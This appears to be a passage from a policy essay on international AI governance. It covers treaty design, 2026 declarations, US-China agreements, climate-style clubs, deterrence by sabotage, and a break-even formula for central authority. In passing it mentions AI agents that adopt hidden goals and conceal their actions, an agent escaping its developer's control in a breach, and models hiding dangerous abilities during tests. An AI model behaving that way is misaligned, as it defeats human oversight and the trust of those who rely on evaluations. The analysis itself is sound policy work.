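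Most protections against capture make paralysis more likely, because each gives somebody another opportunity to block a decision. Suppose an urgent order needs approval from a council, an inspection body, a court and a weighted vote of members. If each has an independent 80% chance of approving a justified order in time, the chance that all four do is only 41%. That rate might be acceptable for a new rule about record-keeping, but not for an order to stop a training run that is going wrong. It makes sense to let one body issue such an order immediately and have the others review it afterwards, with the order lapsing if they don't confirm it.

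When members can't agree, the result depends on the default. The treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute requires approval for medium-sized training runs, so a deadlock would block them. In the nine-key example, a run continues even if the holders split five to four against it. Someone who mainly fears dangerous AI will want training to stop in a deadlock, while someone who mainly fears the authority will want its powers to end. These aims conflict if the whole treaty expires, because the limits on training end along with the authority's powers. A treaty could reduce the conflict by leaving the agreed limits in force for national governments to apply and letting the authority's emergency powers lapse unless members renew them.

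## Whether states will agree

Weighted votes and shared keys are useful only if the most powerful states accept them. By December 2026, governments had signed several declarations on frontier AI, but none obliges a state to admit an inspector or limit a training run.

### What governments have signed

On 21 September, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 20 countries and the European Commission among the original signatories. The signatories agree that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control. They want companies to test models before deployment and let qualified outsiders examine them, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international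 institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach certain capability levels.

Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison goes further than the statement, which asks only that states explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement is not binding and does not define the capability thresholds. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, so support extends beyond Europe. The United States, China, India, Britain and France were not among them. By late November, 32 states had signed.

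The Paris Call, which Macron promoted at the Barbados summit, also brings in companies. Six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the first signatories. The signatories promise to develop a common method for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which leaves authority with national governments.

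The French and Canadian governments published slightly different texts of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Élysée's text includes verification in its list of urgent priorities, but the Canadian text leaves it out. The difference may only be the result of a late edit, but verification is the hardest of these priorities to agree on.

A state's signature on a non-binding text is a poor guide to what it will do later. In early September the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", under which governments should regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the support was unanimous and included China and Russia. It probably did not include South Africa, since the United States had excluded its government from every G20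 meeting this year. Less than three weeks later, three G20 members, Germany, Canada and Australia, signed the call by Stubb and Støre, and in November Australia announced a new AI regulator. G20 leaders have yet to meet to consider adopting the principles. They are due to do so in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the dates in Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*.

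### Two UN bodies without powers

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies with a single resolution in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 independent experts report on non-military AI but may not tell governments what to do. Its first short report on a single issue, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. The experts warn that stopping that attack does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. They think current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, but they do not predict a severe loss of control.

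The UN has no power to review or approve the AI panel's findings, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI panel can therefore publish faster and more bluntly, but governments can more easily disown findings they never approved.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compares the delegations' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while a joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Participants said little about which forum should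 keep AI development from endangering peace. Access to the technology was the subject most likely to lead to commitments.

The consultations before the meeting produced a similar result. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first, as IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports. The Dialogue meets again in May 2027. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, conceded that agreement among the UN's 193 members is "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

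However, different priorities can make a bargain easier. If one government mainly wants computing power and another mainly wants safety tests, each has something the other would accept in exchange.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A treaty's success could depend on the United States and China, which together have 90% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers. The United States has 75% and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's preliminary report, as covered in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*.

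At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. So he accepts that there is a danger but objects to an international body managing it.

President Xi has spoken much more favourably of international rules. He said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control", and asked for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah. In Shenzhen he called for deeper cooperation without giving details. In none of these remarks did he offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. A country that is behind also has an interest in rules that slow the leader. Eastland reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state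 television accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its best models from China.

The agreements between the two governments are modest, and some exist only as remarks by American officials:

| Subject | Evidence for it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Whether it will lead to any commitments |
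| Channel for reporting AI incidents | The same fact sheet | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's television interview, November | Which decisions, and how much involvement |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared remarks before the Shenzhen summit | Whether China agreed to it |

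Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained what would justify using the incident channel. The two presidents were to work out the details in Shenzhen. If they did not, the channel might not be used for an attack like the one on the Australian health portal, which both OpenAI and the Australian officials at first treated as minor.

The military promise is potentially the most important and has the weakest basis. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House account of their meeting. Bessent's unwritten version covers far more decisions, but it is vague. An officer who approves a hundred machine recommendations an hour is involved in every one of them, but has little time to assess each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without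 clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

Small agreements can still lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. An early AI treaty might likewise cover released models and very large data centres, and leave secret research for later.

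American policy may also change. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but his successor might inherit a larger American lead and have less reason to give it up in an agreement.

### Paying states to join

A treaty can benefit the world as a whole and still leave some members worse off. Suppose an agreement would save other countries $50 billion but cost one country $10 billion in lost business. That country will refuse to join unless the others compensate it, and any payment between $10 billion and $50 billion would leave everybody better off. Such side payments, as economists call them, can take the form of money, technology or trade concessions.

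The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, is the best precedent. China and India stayed out at first because replacing the banned chemicals was expensive. In 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined within about two years. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so its success is evidence for using payments and penalties together.

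The natural way to get most countries to join an AI treaty is to offer them access to technology and expertise. Members could receive computing power, help in setting up a safety institute, or cheap use of the best models in return for reporting incidents and accepting inspections. This would suit the governments that put capacity-building first in Geneva. If a member breaks the rules, a provider can cut off its access to a model that runs on the provider's own computers, but can't take back model weights it has already handed over. An exporter can refuse to send more chips but can't easily recover those already delivered.

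Payments are especially problematic for dangerous technology, because a state can earn more by threatening to do harm. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two civilian reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted about eight years, but the agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. It is therefore safer to pay a state to stop in instalments, each conditional on an inspection.

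No fund could plausibly compensate the United States for losing its lead in AI, which its leaders value for military as well as commercial reasons. Instead, the United States and China would each have to accept limits in return for the other doing the same, and the United States might also sell China some chips in exchange for access to its data centres. Washington already licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200, so it treats chip controls as negotiable. But the chips would also help China catch up, and many Americans would think that selling them created a larger risk than the deal removed.

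### Clubs that penalise outsiders

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a different way to gain members. Cutting emissions is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit. In Nordhaus's club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Joining avoids the tariff, so it is worthwhile even for a government that cares nothing about the climate.

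Suppose that following the club's rules would cost a country $6 billion a year, and that it exports $200 billion of goods a year to members. If its exporters bear the whole tariff, a 2% tariff costs them $4 billion and the country stays out, while a 4% tariff costs them $8 billion and it joins. But if only $100 billion of those exports went to members, the 4% tariff would cost $4 billion and the country would stay out. A club therefore needs to be large before its penalties work, which makes the first few members the hardest to find.

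In Nordhaus's simulations, coalitions that cut emissions substantially were stable only if they penalised non-members. Quite small tariffs could hold a large club together at moderate carbon prices, but a club with very strict targets was much harder to sustain. An AI club would face the same limit. Governments might report incidents to avoid a 4% tariff, but few that expected superintelligence to let them dominate everyone else would give it up to avoid the same tariff.

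The tariff in Nordhaus's plan covers all goods, however much pollution their production caused. Most of a country's emissions come from producing things it uses at home, such as electricity, so a tax on the carbon in its exports would barely affect it. A penalty aimed only at AI products would also be weak, because developers could still sell them at home. A general tariff would hurt more, but it would also punish farmers and carmakers for the conduct of a few laboratories, and members would pay more for their imports.

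### What the willing could do alone

Macron's idea of tying market access to the principles of the Paris Call is close to a club. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A coalition could do this without the consent of Washington or Beijing, because it would be regulating its own markets. It would target companies, which want customers and are easier to pressure than states.

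However, the coalition has few chips. According to the UN panel, all countries except the United States and China together have about 10% of leading supercomputer capacity. If members excluded the best American models, their own businesses would lose tools that competitors elsewhere could still use. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs, or cut off foreign users as it did in June. The company that makes essential chipmaking machines is in the Netherlands, which has signed both declarations. Withholding those machines would be a far stronger threat than closing a market, but it would also disrupt the coalition's own chip supply.

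A coalition would probably do best with requirements that cost companies little compared with the sales at stake. A duty to warn foreign victims within three days meets this test, as does access for outside evaluators, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted in some form. A limit on training doesn't, because a company might value leading the field more than selling in Canada.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, thinks pursuing a world agreement is a distraction. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that it would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison. His point about delay is sound, and governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate. But the Medicare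 case suggests that convictions would be hard to obtain where the law requires proof of intent, and European law largely exempts testing before a model goes on sale.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also restrain each other without agreeing on anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence before it succeeded, for fear that the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the AI. Since every power would know this, none could safely try to gain dominance. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

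A state could carry out the threat in stages, starting with spying, then secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then open cyberattacks on power plants or data centres, and finally bombing the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already capable of sabotage. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, because threats between states would not address that danger.

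The deterrence proposal is attractive when the two main powers distrust each other and one of them rejects global rules, because it needs no treaty, central body or vote. But it works only if a state can detect a rival's AI project, recognise in time that it is dangerous, and be believed when it threatens to attack.

A threat of sabotage can fail to deter a government that has only moderate doubts about whether a rival would notice its AI project and then attack. Suppose the government values an undisturbed race at 60 points, loses 50 if the rival sabotages it, and gets nothing for restraint. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above about 55% (60/110). If it sees a 70% chance that the rival would notice the project and a 70% chance that the rival would then dare to attack, the combined chance is 49%, and racing still looks worthwhile. If both chances were 80%, the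 combined chance would be 64%, and it would hold back.

Such doubts are reasonable. OpenAI took more than a week to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face, and a foreign spy trying to interpret events inside a laboratory would have far less information. Training a superintelligence might look like ordinary commercial work until very late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that states would therefore have to draw the line well before superintelligence, at activities they could recognise in time. But the earlier they drew the line, the more ordinary research would count as a reason to attack, and the less believable the threat would be.

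Sabotage also mostly just delays AI development. Engineers can restart a spoiled run from a saved copy, and a government that expects attacks can bury its data centres or spread them out. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power, which might not believe the threat until the attack came and then retaliate. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which requires no attack while peace lasts, sabotage requires a state to attack first, based on an uncertain judgement about another state's research.

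The threat also wouldn't make a careless project safer unless a rival noticed the carelessness. It could even encourage secrecy, which would make outside safety checks harder. The arrangement would be more stable if both sides agreed on what counted as a dangerous project, had a way to talk in a crisis and could inspect each other's data centres, but agreeing to all this would give them most of a treaty. Deterrence is therefore more convincing as a reason for the two governments to negotiate than as a replacement for negotiation.

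Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to have become less confident about controlling the technology. VOA reports that he wrote in an essay on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. If he is right, a threat that only delays such a system would leave the main problem unsolved.

### What polls can show

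The public supports international rules more than Trump does. For a 2025 study, the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 76% wanted international laws on AI, compared with 69% who wanted regulation by their national government. People could support both, so the result doesn't mean that they would prefer a world body to their own government.

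American polls of the same year found strong support for caution. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults, 80% said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, rather than speed up development even if that meant fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines two different opinions, since someone who wants proof of safety first may oppose a permanent ban. The institute also campaigns for restrictions, so its wording deserves a careful reading.

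All three surveys came before the break-ins of 2026, so support may have grown since. They are still weak evidence that voters would accept a treaty that required sacrifices. KPMG mentioned no drawbacks when it asked about international law. Gallup mentioned slower development, but not the possibility of China going faster, foreign inspectors in American laboratories, or higher prices because of tariffs on countries outside the agreement.

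Research on climate treaties suggests that public support depends heavily on the terms. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between imaginary agreements with different terms. Support fell sharply as the monthly cost to households rose, and increased when more countries took part. A similar experiment on AI would be far more informative than another survey question about whether rules are desirable. If the pattern held, an AI treaty without China would lose American support because fewer countries would share the burden and because the United States could fall behind.

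Even firm public support might not produce a treaty. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one, and a president who opposes a treaty need never submit it. Few people vote mainly on AI, while the companies affected follow the details closely. China's leaders do not depend on winning elections. Polls are better evidence that the public would let a willing government negotiate than that a treaty will follow.

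## How to judge whether more central authority is justified

A government willing to negotiate a treaty would still have to decide which powers to give up. Members of the European Union (EU) have faced this question for decades, and economists have studied the similar question of which jobs suit central or local government. Their answers provide most of a test for whether more central authority over AI is justified.

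### What lawyers and economists ask

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, one of its *Title I Common Provisions*, sets two conditions for subsidiarity. Where the EU shares a power with its members, it may act only if they can't achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the action's "scale or effects". National failure alone doesn't justify central action, since a central body might fail too. The article also requires proportionality, so the EU must do no more than the aim requires. A protocol in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires lawmakers to support their reasons with figures wherever possible.

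The EU has rarely enforced subsidiarity strictly. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law, and if the objections reach a third of their votes (a quarter for police and criminal justice), whoever proposed the law must review it. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, this has happened three times. The European Commission withdrew one proposal, though it denied that the proposal broke the principle, and kept the other two. A 2021 parliamentary working paper found that the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. The measures may have been sound, but the court also gives EU institutions wide discretion. An AI treaty should therefore let somebody outside the central body apply the subsidiarity test and refuse that body a power.

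The economists' version is the decentralisation theorem, which Wallace Oates published in 1972. It holds that decisions should stay local unless centralisation saves costs or one place's choices affect others. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) explains that local governments know more than central government about what people want and what it costs to provide. Political pressure for equal treatment also makes it hard for a central government to vary services from place to place.

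Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, uses a simple model to show how these considerations trade off. Two regions pay for a public good, such as clean air, and a fraction α of what each spends also benefits the other. Separate governments match spending to local tastes but ignore the benefit to their neighbours. A central government takes that benefit into account but provides the same amount of the good to both regions.

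Suppose utility is logarithmic, so each extra unit of the good is worth less than the last. If one region gives the good a weight of 5 and the other a weight of 4, central provision is better once α passes about 12%. If the weights are 6 and 3, α has to pass about 43%. By the same reasoning, cross-border effects justify a common AI rule only if they are large enough, and the more countries disagree about what the rule should be, the larger those effects have to be.

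Oates also doubts that competition between governments usually ruins regulation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the American states, and none of the studies he cites found that environmental quality or spending on pollution control fell as a result. This is only a partial guide to AI, because federal law still set minimum standards for the states, and no world law does that for countries. But the claim that developers will leave countries with strict rules still needs evidence.

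In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) apply similar ideas to nine areas of AI policy. They consider four factors: cross-border effects, companies moving to avoid strict rules, countries' unequal ability to govern AI, and the need for national rules to work together. They find strong benefits from international action on incident monitoring, model evaluations, risk management, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and ways to trace where online content came from. They find lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, the origin of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias.

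Such lists involve judgement. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the UN's telecommunications agency, includes data privacy among the subjects that states might regulate internationally. The four factors also cover only the reasons states might want to act together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the same four but adds some costs of doing so, including less national sovereignty, fewer experiments with different rules, and slow negotiations. Neither list accounts for the danger that a central body could abuse its power.

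### Seven conditions

Combining these ideas with the particular dangers of AI gives seven conditions for moving a power to an international body:

1. The harm is grave and hard to reverse.
2. It crosses borders.
3. National law cannot prevent it in time.
4. Other parties can detect breaches of the rule.
5. The central body is likely to work.
6. The danger of abuse that it adds is smaller than the danger that it removes.
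7. No narrower measure would do.

This order saves effort because, if national law can prevent a harm, nobody needs to estimate the risk of world tyranny to reject a world authority over it. EU law does not require grave harm or a comparison with the danger of abuse, but the EU has no army and its members can leave. An authority that could stop any country from training a model needs a stronger justification.

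Proportionality also affects how strictly to apply the conditions. An office that forwards warnings restricts people very little, so it can be worth having even if most of the incidents it handles are minor. An agency that can halt training should meet every condition in full.

A measure can be narrower by giving the centre less power, covering fewer countries or lasting for less time. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) mentions two ways to stabilise a world in which a technology makes mass destruction easy: centralising control of the technology, or monitoring it closely enough to catch anybody about to misuse it. Monitoring on that scale would still be intrusive, but it would leave control of the technology dispersed. If it worked, central control would be unnecessary.

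### A break-even formula

Comparing the danger of abuse with the danger removed takes some arithmetic. Let C₀ be the chance of catastrophe without the central body and C₁ the chance with it. Let T be the chance of tyranny that the body adds, and B how bad tyranny is compared with catastrophe, so that B = 1 if they are equally bad. Centralisation can be justified only if:

C₀ − C₁ > T × B

Suppose the body would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, and tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe. That reduction is 6 percentage points, so the body may add at most 12 points to the chance of tyranny (6 ÷ 0.5). These numbers are illustrative, and both chances must cover the same period.

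The value of B depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If it means human extinction, tyranny is probably the lesser evil, since people might one day overthrow a tyrant. If it means the death of 15% of humanity, the threshold for devastation in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, a tyranny lasting centuries could easily be worse. With B = 2, the limit in the example falls from 12 points to 3.

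So far the example assumes that the body works and that every developer is subject to it. The limit falls quickly without those assumptions:

| Situation (with B = 0.5) | Expected fall in the chance of catastrophe | Most tyranny risk the body may add |
|---|---|---|
| The body works and covers everyone | 6 points | 12 points |
| It has a 50% chance of working, and otherwise does nothing | 3 points | 6 points |
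| It has a 50% chance of working, and otherwise raises the risk to 12% through false reassurance | 2 points | 4 points |
| It works, but 40% of the danger comes from countries that stay out | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| It has a 50% chance of working, and 40% of the danger comes from outside | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |

Rivals that don't join can make the result even worse. If the members' restraint let a less careful country take the lead, and this added 4 points to the risk, the fall of 3.6 points would become a rise of 0.4. The body would then do more harm than good, however well its members protected it from abuse.

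Reducing the estimated danger of tyranny by the same 50% as the safety benefit would be a mistake, because a body could fail to find secret data centres and still be very good at harassing its critics.

A proposal for central authority should be judged by what it adds to the best narrower measure. If licensing laws in the leading countries would cut the risk from 10% to 5% without any treaty, and a world authority would cut it to 4%, the authority's benefit is only 1 percentage point. With B = 0.5, it would be justified only if it added at most 2 points to the chance of tyranny. People who argue for central authority tend to compare it with doing nothing, which is probably their most common mistake.

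Opponents can make the opposite mistake of assuming that tyranny requires a central body. A state that won an unregulated race might dominate everyone else, so a treaty that prevented such a victory could reduce the chance of tyranny, which would make T negative.

The formula also omits what people lose by going without useful AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might greatly extend human life, so people who hope to live long enough to benefit have a strong reason to want it early. If a delay were as bad as 1 extra point of catastrophe risk, the limit in the original example would fall from 12 points to 10.

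### Why careful people disagree

Two people can apply the formula correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal, because they estimate the risk of catastrophe differently. Suppose a new authority would add 5 percentage points to the chance of tyranny, with B = 0.5, so it has to remove at least 2.5 points of catastrophe risk. Someone who puts the total risk at 2% must reject it, even if it would work perfectly. Someone who puts the risk at 30% and expects the authority to remove a quarter of it should support it, because that is a reduction of 7.5 points.

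Much of the dispute over central authority has this form, although the participants seldom state their numbers. Bryan Caplan, however, has estimated the risk of lasting totalitarianism. With B = 0.5, his estimates imply that a single world government would have to reduce catastrophe risk by about 12.5 percentage points to be justified, which is impossible if the total risk is only 10%. An agency that made such a government 2 points more likely would need to reduce catastrophe risk by only a quarter of a point. So someone who accepts Caplan's estimates can still support a limited agency.

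Nobody can measure these chances, and an advocate can choose numbers that give any answer. The formula is more useful for finding which number would have to change to change someone's mind. If every plausible set of numbers gives the same answer, the dispute is settled, and this is nearly true of two of the four proposals below.

### Four proposals

| Condition | AI in hiring | Incident reporting | Limit on training | Joint project |
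|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave, irreversible harm | Rarely | Sometimes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Crosses borders | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National law falls short | No | Yes, for foreign victims | Probably | Probably |
| Breaches detectable | Yes | Partly | Large runs only | Only with inspection of rivals |
| Body likely to work | Doubtful | Yes | Only if the US and China join | Uncertain |
| Abuse is the smaller danger | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
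| No narrower measure | No | Yes | Yes, if national limits fail | No |
| Verdict | Keep national | Adopt now | Prepare now | Reject for now |

Software that screens job applications can seriously harm people by rejecting them unfairly. But a court can usually order compensation, and the employer is normally subject to the applicant's own courts. Even a city can regulate the practice. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias.

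The best argument for a global rule on bias is moral. Coeckelbergh makes this argument for global governance in general and applies it to bias too. To the objection that cultures differ, he replies that most ethical guidelines share certain values, such as those in UNESCO's recommendation on AI. But countries that agree on fairness can still disagree about which groups to protect and what counts as proof of discrimination. Under Oates's theorem, these large differences in preferences and the small spillovers between countries count against a global rule.

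Dennis and colleagues rate the benefits of international action on bias as lower or mixed. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, summarises it in *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, which recommends national rules or a lighter form of cooperation for such areas. Countries without a law on bias need help writing and enforcing one more than they need a world regulator. A voluntary standard for testing hiring software could save companies money without a central authority.

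The case for compulsory reporting of cross-border incidents is much stronger, because the Medicare breach showed how little a victim's government can demand of a foreign developer. A treaty could require members to make their developers warn victims abroad, and a small office could pass the warnings on.

The weakest part of this proposal is detection, since a company that hides an incident may never be caught. But an imperfect duty to disclose would be better than leaving disclosure to the company's discretion, and an office with no power over models could do little harm. National laws could achieve the same result if every country with a frontier developer passed one, but a treaty gives each country something in return for protecting foreigners.

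Members would also need to agree on which incidents are serious. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) suggests an international risk classification modelled on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which rates nuclear events from 1 to 7. The nuclear scale covers failures of safety systems as well as injuries and radiation leaks. An AI scale that also covered safety failures could have rated the Medicare breach higher than the "low" that Australian officials chose, because an agent had escaped its developer's control, even though it apparently read no patient records.

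The case for a verified limit on the largest training runs depends far more on numerical estimates. If such runs could produce a system that nobody can control, the harm would be irreversible and would reach every country. The United States and China could each limit their own developers, but each may refuse while it fears that the other won't do the same. Inspectors could detect very large runs, though some of the tools are years from ready. A fixed limit would also become steadily less effective as better training methods allowed developers to build equally capable systems with less computing power.

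Suppose national licensing would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and a verified limit would cut it to 5% but has only a 50% chance of working. The limit's expected benefit is then 1.5 points, half of the 3-point improvement over licensing. With B = 0.5, it is justified only if it adds no more than 3 points of tyranny risk. An arrangement in which the two powers inspect each other, and nobody gains sole control of the best model, could plausibly stay below that. If all the catastrophe risks were a tenth as large, the most it could add would be 0.3 points, which would be much harder to guarantee.

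Governments should prepare for a limit now but not yet create a permanent world body to enforce it. They can fund the inspection tools, register chips and negotiate the terms. The agreement needs the United States and China above all, so a treaty between those two should come first, as a narrower measure than a world agency.

The joint project fails the test on present evidence. It shares the limit's main difficulty, because states would have to detect and stop rival projects before it could have a monopoly. It also gives one organisation sole control of the most capable AI. Suppose the project has the same 50% chance of working as the limit, but would reduce the risk to 4% instead of 5%. Its additional benefit would be half a point, so it would be justified only if it added no more than 1 point more tyranny risk than the limit. Davidson and Hadshar's doubts about a monopoly's promises make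 so small an increase difficult to believe.

This verdict could change if verification proved impossible but states could still merge the few leading developers. The limit would then no longer be a workable alternative, and we should credit the project with a much larger reduction. A joint project that did only safety research and had no monopoly would already pass easily, because it would have no power over anyone.

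### Powers that wait for a trigger

States could agree on a strong central authority's powers in advance, keep those powers dormant until a stated event, and let them expire after a fixed time. That way, they could have the authority when they need it without creating it today. The compute threshold in *International Agreements on AI Safety* is part of a similar plan, which the paper calls a conditional treaty.

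The Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency and issue temporary recommendations to governments. These recommendations are not binding and lapse after three months unless renewed. An AI treaty could go further and allow large training runs to be suspended for 90 days.

Training compute is easy to measure, but a trigger based on it becomes less accurate as methods improve. A trigger based on a dangerous ability is closer to the real concern, but a model might hide the ability during tests, and governments could argue over the results. A serious accident would be the most convincing trigger, but some of the harm would already have happened.

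The main objection is that the trigger may come too late. The World Health Organization learned of an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August, when almost 1,000 people had died. AI could leave less time. Suppose the trigger is a test score one-eighth as high as the dangerous level. If scores double every four months, states have a year to act. If AI begins to speed up its own development and scores double every month, they have three months. A body that needs six months to hire inspectors and find the chips would be ready in the first case but three months late in the second.

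States can gain time by setting up the chip registry, the inspectors and the legal right of entry in advance, so that only the power to halt training depends on the trigger. They can also make the halt automatic and require a vote to lift it, which avoids the kind of delay that occurred with Ebola. And they can set several triggers, any one of which is enough.

Adding triggers or making them fire earlier produces more false alarms. If three triggers each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is about 14%. A short expiry period makes this tolerable, since a mistaken halt would stop training for 90 days and existing models would keep running. But a real danger might last much longer, so members would need to be able to renew the halt on fresh evidence.

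None of this would help if the dangerous step took only days, or if nobody recognised it. Someone who expects that kind of intelligence explosion has good reason to want a limit already in force, but has to accept the larger risk of abuse that comes with it. Bostrom and colleagues also mention favouring a path of development that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, to use only if the world needs stabilising. This would be quick, but nothing could make that actor give up its advantage afterwards.

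A joint project suits this approach poorly for the same reason. It would need years to hire researchers and build data centres, so work would have to start before the trigger. A treaty can also set a date when an inspector's power to halt training ends, but the members of a joint project would still have the model after the treaty expired.
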